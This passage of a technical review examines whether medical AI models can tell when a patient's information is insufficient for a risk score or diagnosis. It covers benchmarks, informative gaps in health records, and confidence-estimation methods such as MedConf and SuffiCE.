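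Asking the models to check their own work didn't help. In a separate session, o3-pro judged all 32 of its base-prompt answers to the undeterminable cases correct, but only 11 were. No clinicians took the test for comparison. Watanabe and colleagues assume that people would score 100% because the task is pure arithmetic. That is true in principle, but a tired doctor might score lower.

### What newer models can do

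All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones have since appeared. In October 2026 the same group, Watanabe and colleagues, published *When to Stop Asking*, the source of the strict definition of sufficiency given earlier. In its test, a model sees two incomplete cases at once and must pick the one with enough information to settle the score, so guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 34% of the 120 basic pairs with reasoning off and on 1.7% at its highest reasoning setting. For Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in the earlier test, reasoning cut the error rate from 42.5% to 12.5%.

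The format makes the task easier in one respect, because the model can rely on exactly one of the two cases being determinable. A model that chooses well between them might still answer too soon when given a single case, which this experiment didn't test.

The newer paper also corrects a weakness in the older one. ClinDet-Bench made its incomplete cases by removing more and more facts, so the undeterminable cases usually contained fewer facts than the determinable ones. A model could have classified some cases correctly based only on how much information they contained. In the new test, both cases in a basic pair are missing the same number of items. The researchers then add one relevant fact to one case without changing whether it is determinable.

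For example, suppose a patient has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and their age and history of stroke are unknown. Their CHADS2 total could be anywhere from 1 to 4. If we learn that the patient is under 75, the range narrows to 1 to 3. The record is more complete, but we still can't tell whether the total is at least 2.

All five models were more likely to classify an undeterminable case as determinable after such an addition. With reasoning on, the error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 10% to 24.2% for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model. GPT-5.5's rate rose only from 1.7% to 5%, which may be chance. Irrelevant sentences of the same length had the opposite effect when reasoning was off, so the longer text alone doesn't explain the errors. Watanabe and colleagues call this *factor coverage bias*. The models partly treat having more relevant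 facts as having enough of them, and requiring a minimum percentage of completeness would repeat that mistake.

One way round the problem is to take the judgement away from the language model. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) had a model read each patient's notes and mark every item of a score as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculated the possible totals and requested only facts that could change the category. One of the six calculators was HEART, a chest pain score in which 0 to 3 points means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk. Suppose the only missing item is the blood test for troponin (a sign of heart damage), which is worth up to 2 points. If the patient has 2 points from the other items, the total could be anything from 2 to 4, so the code requests the troponin result. If the patient has no points from the other items, the result can't move them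 out of the low-risk group, so the code requests nothing.

On 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, with a simulated clinician answering, this method put 99.4% of patients in the right category and asked an average of 0.92 questions per case. Completing the record by asking for every missing item gave the same accuracy but took 1.78 questions per case, about half of which couldn't have changed the decision.

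Vera Zúñiga also let a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, run the whole process, including asking questions and using the calculator. It was right in 99.6% of cases and answered too early in 0.2%. This was far better than the 2025 models did on ClinDet-Bench, though here the model could ask for missing information. When the simulated clinician sometimes didn't know the answer or gave a wrong one, the model's accuracy fell to 83.5% and it answered too early in 2.7% of cases. The code's accuracy fell to 87%, but it never answered too early.

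### From scores to open diagnosis

Determinability is easy to define for scores because each score has a fixed list of facts that count. Only the five CHADS2 items can change a CHADS2 total. A total of 2 means high risk by definition, so the rule establishes the patient's risk category, but not whether the patient will have a stroke.

ClinDet-Bench includes the Alvarado score for appendicitis, but a patient's Alvarado category may be settled while the diagnosis is still uncertain. A recent trip, a new medicine or an operation years ago could each suggest another disease, and nobody can list in advance every fact that might. Under the strict definition of sufficiency, doctors would therefore almost never have enough information to make a diagnosis.

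A partial solution is to limit the possible diagnoses to a fixed list. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) split published case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and revealed them one at a time. Each case came with the confirmed diagnosis and nine plausible alternatives written by a language model. The evidence became sufficient once the observations had ruled out all nine alternatives.

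A points table cannot determine when an alternative has been ruled out, so someone still has to make that judgment. Feng and colleagues used three AI models from different companies and kept only the cases in which all three chose the same observation. After this and other checks, 1,050 cases remained from 36,020 usable reports, so the set probably favours illnesses with one telling finding. Whether the evidence is enough also depends on which candidates are listed, and adding an eleventh might make the same evidence insufficient.

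Skill with scores may not carry over to this kind of task. Reasoning improved every model's judgement in *When to Stop Asking*, but in Feng and colleagues' test, seven models diagnosed too early in 94% to nearly 100% of cases with reasoning on, and all seven did so less often with it off. The contrast shows that a good result on CHADS2 can't be taken as evidence that a model will stop collecting facts about a stomach ache at the right time. Because the two tests used mostly different models and very different formats, it doesn't show that reasoning is harmful in diagnosis. Models also differ from one another in when they stop. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models identical evidence in 200 diagnostic situations, and in 137 the models didn't all make the same choice between diagnosing, asking for another fact and passing the case to a clinician.

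In diagnosis, doctors can fall back on the value of information and ask whether any reasonably likely finding would change what they do next.

### What a blank in the record can mean

So far a missing fact has simply been unknown. In a real record, the blank has a cause, and the cause can be a clue to the missing value. Suppose Emma's record doesn't mention diabetes. There are at least four possible reasons:

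- *Nobody asked.* The blank says almost nothing about whether she has it.
- *Nobody did the test.* Her doctor may have seen no reason to measure her blood sugar, which makes diabetes somewhat less likely. She may also have missed the appointment.
- *The finding was normal and nobody wrote it down.* The doctor checked and left out a negative result, as busy doctors often do.
- *The information is stored elsewhere.* Another clinic may have been treating her diabetes for years.

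The last two would leave the same gap in her record, but she is at low risk in one case and high risk in the other. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records*, a study of laboratory results, gives several reasons for such gaps: doctors order some tests only for very specific illnesses, screening may reach some groups more than others, and patients may receive care in several health systems. Age, income and access to care can affect how complete a person's record is.

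Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) warn in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* that restricting a study, or a test of an AI, to patients whose records look complete introduces its own biases. One likely reason is that people with extensive records tend to see doctors often.

### When the blank is itself a clue

Researchers call a gap in a patient's record *informative* when it helps predict the patient's health. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* gives the example of cholesterol tests. A family doctor may not order one for a patient they consider at low risk of heart disease, so patients with no cholesterol result may have a better outlook than those with one.

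Knowing that a test was ordered, and when, can help predict a patient's survival even without the result. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with the patient's chance of survival, regardless of the result. Timing could be compared with results for 174 tests, and for 118 of these, when and how often doctors ordered the test predicted three-year survival better than the result did. A test ordered at an unusual hour may mean that someone was already worried about the patient.

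*Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning* shows how this might work for a single test. The odds that doctors had ordered a test for C-reactive protein (CRP, a marker of inflammation) seven days after surgery were about six times as high for patients who developed an infection as for those who didn't.

This invented example uses the same odds ratio to show how informative a missing CRP result would then be. Of 1,000 patients, 100 develop an infection. Doctors order a CRP test for 60 of those 100 and for 180 of the other 900.

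| | Infection | No infection | Total | Chance of infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP ordered | 60 | 180 | 240 | 25% |
| CRP not ordered | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Knowing that a CRP test was ordered raises the estimated chance of infection from 10% to 25%, even without the result, and knowing that no test was ordered lowers it to about 5%. An AI that ignores missing tests loses this information. But 40 of the 100 infections are among the untested patients, so a missing test is weak evidence about any one of them and is certainly not equivalent to a normal result.

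### Filling in the gaps

Many prediction programs can't accept an empty field, so developers fill it in, which statisticians call *imputation*. A simple method is to use the average of the recorded values. In the example above, this would give the 760 untested patients the average CRP of the 240 whom doctors chose to test, making the untested patients look sicker than they are. Another method is to assume a normal value, which suits most of the 760 but hides the 40.

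Assuming that missing test results are normal can work better than estimating them. *Preserving Informative Presence* examined an AI early-warning score for hospital patients that makes this assumption by default. Its predictions were worse when the gaps were filled with averages or statistical estimates instead, probably because doctors often skip tests for patients who look well. Adding whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, to a simpler model that used only age and vital signs raised its AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849.

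Vera Zúñiga found the opposite for risk scores. Treating every gap as normal cut accuracy on the synthetic cases from 99.4% to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. This is partly because of how he built the cases. Each fact had the same 30% chance of being left out, whether it was normal or not, so a blank gave almost no indication that the missing fact was normal. He also made half the cases undeterminable, which probably made wrong assumptions more damaging than in an ordinary set of patients.

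MedCalc-Bench, a standard test of medical calculation, treats anything a report doesn't mention as absent or normal. Vera Zúñiga found that only 52% of 584 published case reports from the test contained enough information to settle the patient's category. The share was 90% for PERC, a checklist for ruling out a blood clot in the lung, where one failed item settles the category, and 13% for HEART, a risk score for patients with chest pain. Assuming that everything missing was normal gave the right category for 69% of the reports overall and 22% for HEART. Errors in reading the reports account for some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it.

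The two findings are compatible because the programs are used for different tasks. An early-warning score ranks many patients by risk, and a guess that is right for most of them can improve the ranking. A chest-pain score sorts one patient into a category, and a wrong guess about the troponin result can lead a doctor to send home someone with a damaged heart. Vera Zúñiga recommends keeping "unknown" separate from "absent" throughout, and using the highest-risk category still possible when nobody can supply the missing fact.

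What a program learns from missing data also depends on why clinicians left it out. If a hospital tested everyone for CRP on day seven, the test order would no longer be a warning sign, but a program trained elsewhere would still flag every patient. The difference is even greater for a chatbot that people use at home, because when a user doesn't mention diabetes, no doctor has examined them and decided that a test wasn't needed.

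## Do ordinary confidence scores register missing information?

An open diagnosis has no points table to show which facts still matter, so developers often use the model's confidence to decide whether it should answer or ask another question. This works only if confidence is lower when an important fact is missing. As Ren and colleagues point out, researchers developed the usual confidence scores for arithmetic and logic problems, which include all the information needed to solve them.

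### Three kinds of score

Ren and colleagues calculate one score of each kind for the patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. In this example, the model's diagnosis is appendicitis.

*Token probability* uses the probabilities that a language model gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) when choosing what to write. Here the model wrote "append" with a probability of 0.3204, "icit" with 0.9722 and "is" with 0.9999. The average is 0.764, so the score is 76 out of 100.

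*Agreement among repeated answers* relies on the randomness in that choice, which can lead the model to give different answers to the same question. The more often the answers agree, the higher the score. In 15 attempts, the model answered appendicitis ten times, acute gastroenteritis three times and viral gastroenteritis twice. The score is the percentage of attempts that gave the most common answer, in this case 67. A more elaborate version, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

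*Stated confidence* is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is. After a short explanation, the model wrote that it would rate the "uncertainty" of its answer as 60. That could mean a confidence of 40, but Ren and colleagues count it as 60.

The patient's three symptoms were the same each time. But if the model had to ask another question whenever its confidence was below 70, it would give a diagnosis under the token score and ask a question under the other two. Scores of the same kind can differ even more. Multiplying the three token probabilities gives 31%, the chance of writing the whole word, while taking the highest of the three gives almost 100%.

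### Testing 27 methods at six stages

Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods using two models, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1. Ten of the methods are based on token probability, 13 on agreement and four on the model's own judgement. Sixteen need internal probabilities that GPT-4.1 doesn't provide, so the GPT-4.1 results cover only the other 11, none of which is based on token probability.

The patients came from three sources:

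- *DDXPlus:* 171 synthetic patients, whose symptom lists GPT-4.1 rewrote as conversations with a doctor.
- *MediTOD:* 231 conversations between doctors and patients.
- *MedQA:* 181 exam cases without their answer options.

The models gave a diagnosis at each of the six stages, from a single exchange or sentence (the 1% stage) to the full case. Each method scored every diagnosis. Accuracy rose roughly linearly as more of the case appeared.

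The researchers then measured the correlation between confidence and accuracy across the six stages. A correlation of 1 means the two lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The table shows three of the simplest methods.

| Score | Model | DDXPlus | MediTOD | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | Llama-3.1 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Share of most common answer | Llama-3.1 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
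| Share of most common answer | GPT-4.1 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Plain stated confidence | Llama-3.1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Plain stated confidence | GPT-4.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Stated confidence did best, but its performance depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they asked GPT-4.1 for its five best guesses at the confidence instead of one, the correlations fell to between 0.27 and 0.59. Another method, which asks the model several times whether its answer is true and counts how often it answers yes, had correlations of only 0.23 to 0.59 on Llama-3.1. This method resembles the self-check that Watanabe and colleagues tried, which didn't help models identify undeterminable cases either.

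For two agreement methods on Llama-3.1, the published correlations for DDXPlus and MediTOD are identical to three decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so these figures need checking.

### Why token scores and agreement can mislead

Ren and colleagues give an example of each problem. In one, a model wrongly diagnoses "Anticholinergic Toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning, which it writes as five tokens: "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". The model has very low confidence in "Ant", but the remaining tokens are highly predictable because they mostly complete the spelling. The average confidence across the five tokens is 0.754, which is high despite the model's uncertainty at the start.

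Averaging causes this fault, not the token probabilities themselves. The product of the five probabilities would stay low because it can't be higher than the probability of "Ant". But multiplying has the opposite fault, since every extra word lowers the score. "Acute appendicitis" could score lower than "appendicitis" even if both names describe the same illness.

In the other example, the only known symptom is a fever. Ren and colleagues argue that flu, a cold and pneumonia should then come up about equally often, but that the model keeps answering flu because it favours common diseases too much. "Equally often" is probably too strong, since the three illnesses aren't equally common. Still, a model can pick flu every time even when flu is only the best guess, so agreement among its answers measures its consistency rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

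The sampling settings can exaggerate this. In the appendicitis example, Ren and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes the model choose its most likely words even more often. Suppose the model's own probabilities are 60% for flu, 30% for a cold and 10% for pneumonia. That temperature alone would raise the share of flu answers from 60% to about 78%.

Agreement can work well when the question supplies all the facts. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested four confidence scores on ten open models, using 1,810 exam questions from 11 specialties. Semantic entropy did best overall. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, its AUROC was 0.84 in the more common specialties, against 0.66 for average token probability. The answer options also helped, because the researchers could group answers by the option chosen.

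The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC but was among the worst calibrated. These results don't show how the scores would change if a patient's test result were missing, because every question was complete.

### How a correlation of 0.98 can go with poor separation

GPT-4.1's stated confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly across the six stages, but it was much worse at separating individual right answers from wrong ones. The plain version of stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 on DDXPlus and 0.63 on MediTOD. The best version on MedQA, in which the model explains itself first, reached 0.64.

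An invented example shows how both results can hold. A system assesses 100 patients at each of the six stages and gives all patients at a given stage the same confidence score.

| Share of the case revealed | 1% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 28% | 36% | 44% | 52% | 60% |
| Confidence | 70% | 72% | 74% | 76% | 78% | 80% |

Accuracy and confidence both rise in equal steps, so their correlation is 1. But the confidence is useless for comparing two patients at the same stage, where its AUROC is 0.5. The AUROC over all six stages together is 0.66, because more of the right answers come from the later stages, where confidence is higher. These results are close to GPT-4.1's, although this system uses no information about the individual patient.

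The correlation also doesn't measure how high the confidence is. The system is 50 points too confident at the first stage and still 20 points too confident with the full case.

Each of Ren and colleagues' correlations rests on only six points, one for each stage. For a correlation of 0.98, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.82 to nearly 1. That interval is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes independent points and the same patients appear at every stage. The bigger problem is that any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate strongly. Counting the sentences in the record would probably do about as well on this test as GPT-4.1's stated confidence, and adding more patients wouldn't change that.

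### Do existing methods ignore completeness?

Ren and colleagues conclude that current methods "all lack the ability to evaluate input completeness", and propose their own method, MedConf, to correct this. Their argument rests on the example of a model that correctly diagnoses food poisoning from only stomach pain and fever. They didn't measure whether confidence reflects completeness separately from accuracy.

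GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose as the model was given more of each case, so on average it did reflect how much information there was. The conclusion is therefore too strong if taken literally, but the figures support the narrower criticism that ordinary scores are poor at showing whether a particular patient's information is enough.

Another of their experiments supports this narrower view. They added reworded copies of one or two existing exchanges to DDXPlus conversations. The copies added no information, so Llama-3.1's confidence should have stayed the same. Instead, the standard deviation of its stated confidence for a given patient averaged 48% of the mean. If the mean were 60, the standard deviation would be about 29 points, enough to hide the effect of a missing symptom. The figure was 24% when confidence was measured by the share of the most common answer and 15% when it was measured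 by average token probability.

The steadier token score was still a poor guide to when to stop asking questions. In simulated consultations, Ren and colleagues had an AI system question a virtual patient until the system's confidence passed a threshold and then give a diagnosis.

| Score used | Average length (utterances) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
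| Share of most common answer | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |

The token score was often high early, so the system stopped asking questions too soon. A higher threshold would have kept it asking for longer, so part of the difference may come from the researchers' choice of threshold. Even the longest consultations led to a wrong diagnosis nearly two-thirds of the time.

### Alzheimer's disease or depression?

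Revealing a case in stages changes several things at once, because a later sentence may add a crucial fact, a contradiction or nothing useful. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) separated missing information from conflicting information by writing 45 synthetic descriptions of patients whose memory or thinking problems could come from Alzheimer's disease or depression. The evidence favoured one of the two strongly or moderately, or favoured neither, which gave five levels. At each level, some descriptions were clear, some contained conflicting signs, and some left out information such as a relative's account or a memory test.

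Nazzal gave each description to GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, in three prompt formats, for 135 trials in all. The model had to choose one of the two diagnoses and state its confidence. The table shows its average confidence, with accuracy in brackets.

| Evidence | Clear | Conflicting | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for Alzheimer's | 85% (100%) | 81% (100%) | 78% (100%) |
| Moderate for Alzheimer's | 85% (100%) | 73% (44%) | 69% (78%) |
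| Favours neither | 70% | 71% | 64% |
| Moderate for depression | 81% (100%) | 76% (100%) | 71% (100%) |
| Strong for depression | 85% (100%) | 83% (100%) | 75% (100%) |

Confidence averaged 81% for clear descriptions and 71% for those with missing information. Part of that gap arises because leaving out facts also weakens the evidence for a diagnosis. After allowing for this, Nazzal found that missing information lowered confidence by about 5 points, while conflicting information had almost no effect.

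The worst result was for moderate evidence of Alzheimer's with conflicting signs of depression. The model was right in only four of nine trials, but its confidence averaged 73%. Requesting more information only when confidence was below 70% would have missed most of this problem.

The lower confidence for missing information wasn't always accurate either. In three of the four rows with a right answer, the model still chose correctly every time, so its confidence fell further below its accuracy. When the evidence favoured neither of the two possible diagnoses, its confidence was 64% to 71%, when it should have been about 50%.

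Over the 108 trials with a right answer, the AUROC was 0.88, much better than in Ren and colleagues' benchmark. But choosing between two diagnoses is easier than naming one freely. The model also made only seven errors, five of them in the worst group, and each group had only three descriptions, shown three times. Nazzal decided how strongly each sign counted towards a diagnosis, so a "right" answer is the one he intended, not a real patient's confirmed illness.

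He repeated the test with other models. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92, but the smaller GPT-5 nano had only 0.64, lower than the older GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-5.5 got all 108 answers right with an average confidence of 79%. Its confidence still varied with the evidence, but he could not calculate an AUROC without any errors, so testing newer models will require harder cases.

### Results on newer models

*When Confidence Fails* tests GPT-5, but neither of its experiments removes facts about a patient. In one, the researchers took 500 medical exam questions and added warnings that some information might be missing. Under the strongest warning, GPT-5's stated confidence fell only from 81% to 80%, which the paper treats as a failure to register uncertainty. But the questions were as complete as before, and GPT-5's accuracy was 84% with the warning and 83% without it, so there was little reason for its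 confidence to fall.

In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Average confidence was 69% for GPT-5 and 86% for GPT-4o. Two confidence scores for the same answers can differ widely. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, stated an average confidence of 97%, but its token probabilities gave its chosen answers only 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

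Stated confidence can also fail to reflect how hard a case is. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three models with dermatologists on 318 cases. The models' confidence ratings averaged 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 and were almost unrelated to the dermatologists' confidence, with correlations of 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. This isn't a direct test of missing information, because some cases may have been difficult due to poor photographs and others due to unusual diseases.

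Feng and colleagues calculated token probabilities for the ten candidate diagnoses in each case. This avoids the spelling problem because it compares whole diagnoses. When reasoning led the models to answer too early, their confidence didn't fall accordingly. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, grew in all seven models tested with reasoning. For Qwen3.8-27B, it rose from 31 to 74 percentage points.

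In the closest test of this question, Li and colleagues measured whether stated confidence rose when extra evidence about the same patient made a correct answer more likely. On hospital admissions for four abdominal diseases, the correlation between the two changes was 0.25 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.22 for Qwen3.8-27B. On MedQA patients, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.36, so one change accounted for at most about 14% of the variation in the other.

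These figures are far below the 0.98 or more that Ren and colleagues found, mainly because they compared stages rather than individual patients. Li and colleagues also asked for confidence before the model had answered, and they estimated its chance of success from only ten answers. On the hospital admissions, the models were already right more than 80% of the time, which left little room for new evidence to help. These other differences could lower the correlations, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

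For the baby with Hirschsprung disease, Li and colleagues used a token-based score, the model's probability of choosing to answer at once. This score did slightly better, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.41. But on general-knowledge questions that needed three paragraphs to answer, it rose with each relevant paragraph, whether or not that paragraph made the question answerable. With two of the three paragraphs, one model had a 71% probability of choosing to answer but got only 6% of its answers right.

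## How can a system estimate whether it has enough information?

Ordinary confidence scores often change little when a patient's record gains a decisive fact, so some researchers have built methods that directly estimate whether the information is sufficient. MedConf compares the patient's account with the findings that medical texts describe for the suggested disease. SuffiCE trains a model to predict how often it would name the right disease from the facts it has. ConfiDx trains a model on official diagnostic criteria so it can identify which criteria a patient's notes don't meet.

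### MedConf's checklist

Ren and colleagues built MedConf after comparing 27 existing confidence methods. It leaves the language model itself unchanged and works in three steps:

1. *Propose a diagnosis.* The model reads the patient's information and names a disease. For the patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it names appendicitis.
2. *List the expected findings.* A keyword search finds the 15 most relevant passages about that disease in a collection of research papers, textbooks and encyclopedia articles. The model turns them into a list of findings and labels each one strong, moderate or weak. A strong finding is one whose absence seriously weakens the diagnosis.
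3. *Compare.* The model marks each finding as supported, missing or contradicted, and quotes the patient's words as evidence. It then gives a confidence score from 0 to 100.

The list for this patient had eight entries.

| Expected in appendicitis | Importance | Patient's account |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the lower right abdomen | Strong | Missing |
| Nausea and vomiting after the pain begins | Strong | Supported |
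| Tenderness or guarding when a doctor presses there | Strong | Missing |
| Low fever | Moderate | Supported |
| Raised white blood cell count | Moderate | Missing |
| Ultrasound or CT scan of the appendix | Moderate | Missing |
| Earlier episodes of stomach trouble | Weak | Missing |
| A result from a scoring system such as Alvarado | Weak | Missing |

The model scored the diagnosis at 30, with the explanation that nausea and fever fitted it but evidence of pain in the lower right abdomen was missing. Three older methods had scored the same diagnosis between 60 and 76.

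The model is instructed to sort the findings by importance and then choose a number, so the 30 doesn't come from a formula. A simple formula would have given a result close to 30 in this case. With three points for a strong finding, two for a moderate one and one for a weak one, the patient has 5 of 17 possible points, or 29%. But the model could choose a different number from the same table.

The list has some weak entries. The model marked the second row as supported even though the patient mentioned nausea but not vomiting. The Alvarado score adds up several of the other findings, including fever and the white cell count, so it isn't a separate finding. Learning that the patient has never had stomach trouble before would hardly make appendicitis less likely.

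Even so, a doctor can see from this table that nobody has examined the patient's abdomen, which none of the older scores shows. MedConf also distinguishes "missing" from "contradicted", so it doesn't treat an unasked question as a negative answer.

### How well MedConf's scores work

Ren and colleagues tested MedConf on the same patients and models as the older methods. The table compares its AUROC with that of the best older method in each setting.

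| Model | Patients | Best older method | MedConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | DDXPlus | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1 | MediTOD | 0.636 | 0.687 |
| Llama-3.1 | MedQA | 0.766 | 0.796 |
| GPT-4.1 | DDXPlus | 0.682 | 0.795 |
| GPT-4.1 | MediTOD | 0.628 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4.1 | MedQA | 0.667 | 0.690 |

MedConf had the highest AUROC in every comparison, from 0.672 to 0.796, but its average gain was only about 0.05. At an AUROC of 0.69, a wrong diagnosis still scores higher than a right one in about three of every ten pairs. Ren and colleagues didn't test whether the scores were calibrated.

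MedConf's scores also varied the least in the test with reworded copies of existing exchanges. For a given patient, the standard deviation of its score averaged 12% of the mean, compared with 15% to 48% for the three older methods.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using Llama-3.1 and the DDXPlus patients.

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.772 |
| Without the structured format | 0.688 |
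| Without searching medical texts | 0.670 |
| Without the list of findings | 0.657 |
| Without importance labels | 0.639 |

The paper gives the full method's AUROC as 0.772 here but 0.722 in its main results, for the same model and patients. One of the two may be a misprint. If the lower figure is used, removing any one part still reduces AUROC, but by 0.03 to 0.08 instead of 0.08 to 0.13.

The importance labels mattered most. Without them, MedConf counted every expected finding equally and did worse on these patients than asking the model how confident it was, which scored 0.670.

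Ren and colleagues then used MedConf to decide when to stop asking questions in their simulated consultations. The diagnosis was correct 36% of the time, after an average of 17.8 utterances. Using stated confidence had given the same accuracy but required 25.0 utterances. The fairest comparison is probably with agreement among repeated answers, which had taken almost as many utterances as MedConf but reached only 30% accuracy.

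### Atypical patients and rival diagnoses

A list of expected findings describes a typical patient. Suppose a CT scan shows an inflamed appendix in an 80-year-old woman whose pain is in the middle of her abdomen. She has no fever or nausea, and her white cell count is normal. With the points used above, she scores 2 of 17, or 12%, all from the scan, although most surgeons would consider the scan close to decisive. MedConf's model could depart from such a sum, but its instructions don't state that one finding can outweigh all the others.

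The error would usually lead the system to ask more questions rather than make a rash diagnosis, which is safer. It could still delay an urgent operation or lead the system to abandon a correct diagnosis. Ren and colleagues report no separate results for atypical patients.

MedConf also checks only the disease the model proposed. Nausea and fever count in favour of appendicitis, but they fit gastroenteritis just as well, and MedConf never makes a list for gastroenteritis. A finding helps distinguish two diseases only if it's more common in one than in the other.

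Suppose a patient has either appendicitis or gastroenteritis, with equal probability, and fever occurs in 70% of patients with either disease. Learning that the patient has a fever leaves the chance of appendicitis at 50%. Tenderness in the lower right abdomen occurs in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 10% of those with gastroenteritis, so finding it raises the chance of appendicitis to 80 / (80 + 10), or 89%. MedConf would mark both findings as supported. It might label the tenderness strong and the fever moderate, but even a moderate label would give weight to the fever, which didn't change the chance of appendicitis.

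Feng and colleagues built EVD-Harness, a system that compares competing diagnoses to control when a language model may submit one. Beforehand, a language model goes through published case reports and records which diseases doctors confuse, what those diseases have in common and which finding separates them. During a case, the diagnosing model proposes one of ten listed diseases. A second call to the model must then identify which of the patient's findings favour that disease over the others, and whether any missing fact could change the choice. Ordinary code checks that each quoted finding appears in the record. If any of these steps fails, the system waits for more evidence.

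The harness raised the accuracy of all five models tested. Qwen3.8-27B went from 61% to 76%, and the share of cases in which it answered too early fell from 50% to 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, from 34% to 85%, mostly because without the harness it had left 60% of cases unanswered.

In one control experiment, Feng and colleagues tested whether comparing candidates directly helps. They gave the harness the same reference pages either as plain text or in a form that showed which findings each pair of candidates shared and which separated them. The second form raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points in all five models, for example from 67% to 72% for Qwen3.8-27B. So part of the benefit comes from the comparison and not just from having more to read.

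This system has an easier task than MedConf in one respect. It receives a list of ten diseases that always includes the right one, so it can't overlook the true diagnosis altogether. In an ordinary consultation, someone first has to think of the right diagnosis without such a list.

### SuffiCE and the model's own success rate

SuffiCE (Li et al., October 2026) measures how often a model gets the right answer from a given set of facts, and trains the model to predict that rate before it answers. It does not use a list of findings.

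The researchers first made several versions of each patient's case by pairing the history with different combinations of physical examination, imaging and other tests. They made six versions of each of 200 real emergency admissions for appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis or pancreatitis, taken from a collection called MIMIC, and about five versions of each of 209 cases based on MedQA.

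The model gave ten diagnoses for every version, and the share that were correct became the target. On MIMIC, the model chose among the four diseases, while on MedQA it named one freely and an LLM judge decided whether the answer matched.

The researchers then asked the model whether its information was sufficient, with two possible replies: A for "answer now" and S for "seek more information". They took the probability of A, relative to A and S together, as the model's confidence. Training adjusted this number towards the target by reducing a quantity called the loss:

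- loss = −p × ln(c) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − c)

Here p is the share of the ten answers that were correct, c is the confidence, and ln is the natural logarithm. If two of the ten answers were correct, p is 0.2. A confidence of 0.96 then gives a loss of 2.58, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.2 gives the minimum, 0.50. The loss is lowest when the confidence equals the success rate, and a confident mistake produces an especially large loss.

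Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate will often be 40% or 60%. But these errors go in both directions, so they largely cancel out over many training examples. Li and colleagues estimate that the errors account for less than a thirteenth of SuffiCE's remaining Brier score.

For a new patient, the trained model reads the available facts once and estimates the probability of A. Training changes only a copy of the model, so the diagnoses stay the same.

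### What the training improved

Li and colleagues compared SuffiCE with the same model's untrained probability of A and with Platt scaling, a simple correction that raises or lowers all the confidence scores according to one fixed curve without changing their order. All the results come from patients left out of the training.

| Model | Patients | Brier: untrained | Brier: rescaled | Brier: SuffiCE | AUROC: untrained | AUROC: SuffiCE |
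|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | MIMIC | 0.219 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | MedQA | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MIMIC | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MedQA | 0.143 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MIMIC | 0.124 | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MedQA | 0.268 | 0.134 | 0.107 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MIMIC | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
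| Qwen3.5-4B | MedQA | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.103 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The largest fall in the Brier score was 60%, for Qwen3.5-9B on MedQA. But simple rescaling achieves more than half of the improvement in seven of the eight rows, so much of the gain comes from correcting models that were generally too confident or not confident enough. The AUROC gains of up to 0.16 are better evidence that SuffiCE teaches models something about individual cases, because rescaling can't change the order of the scores.

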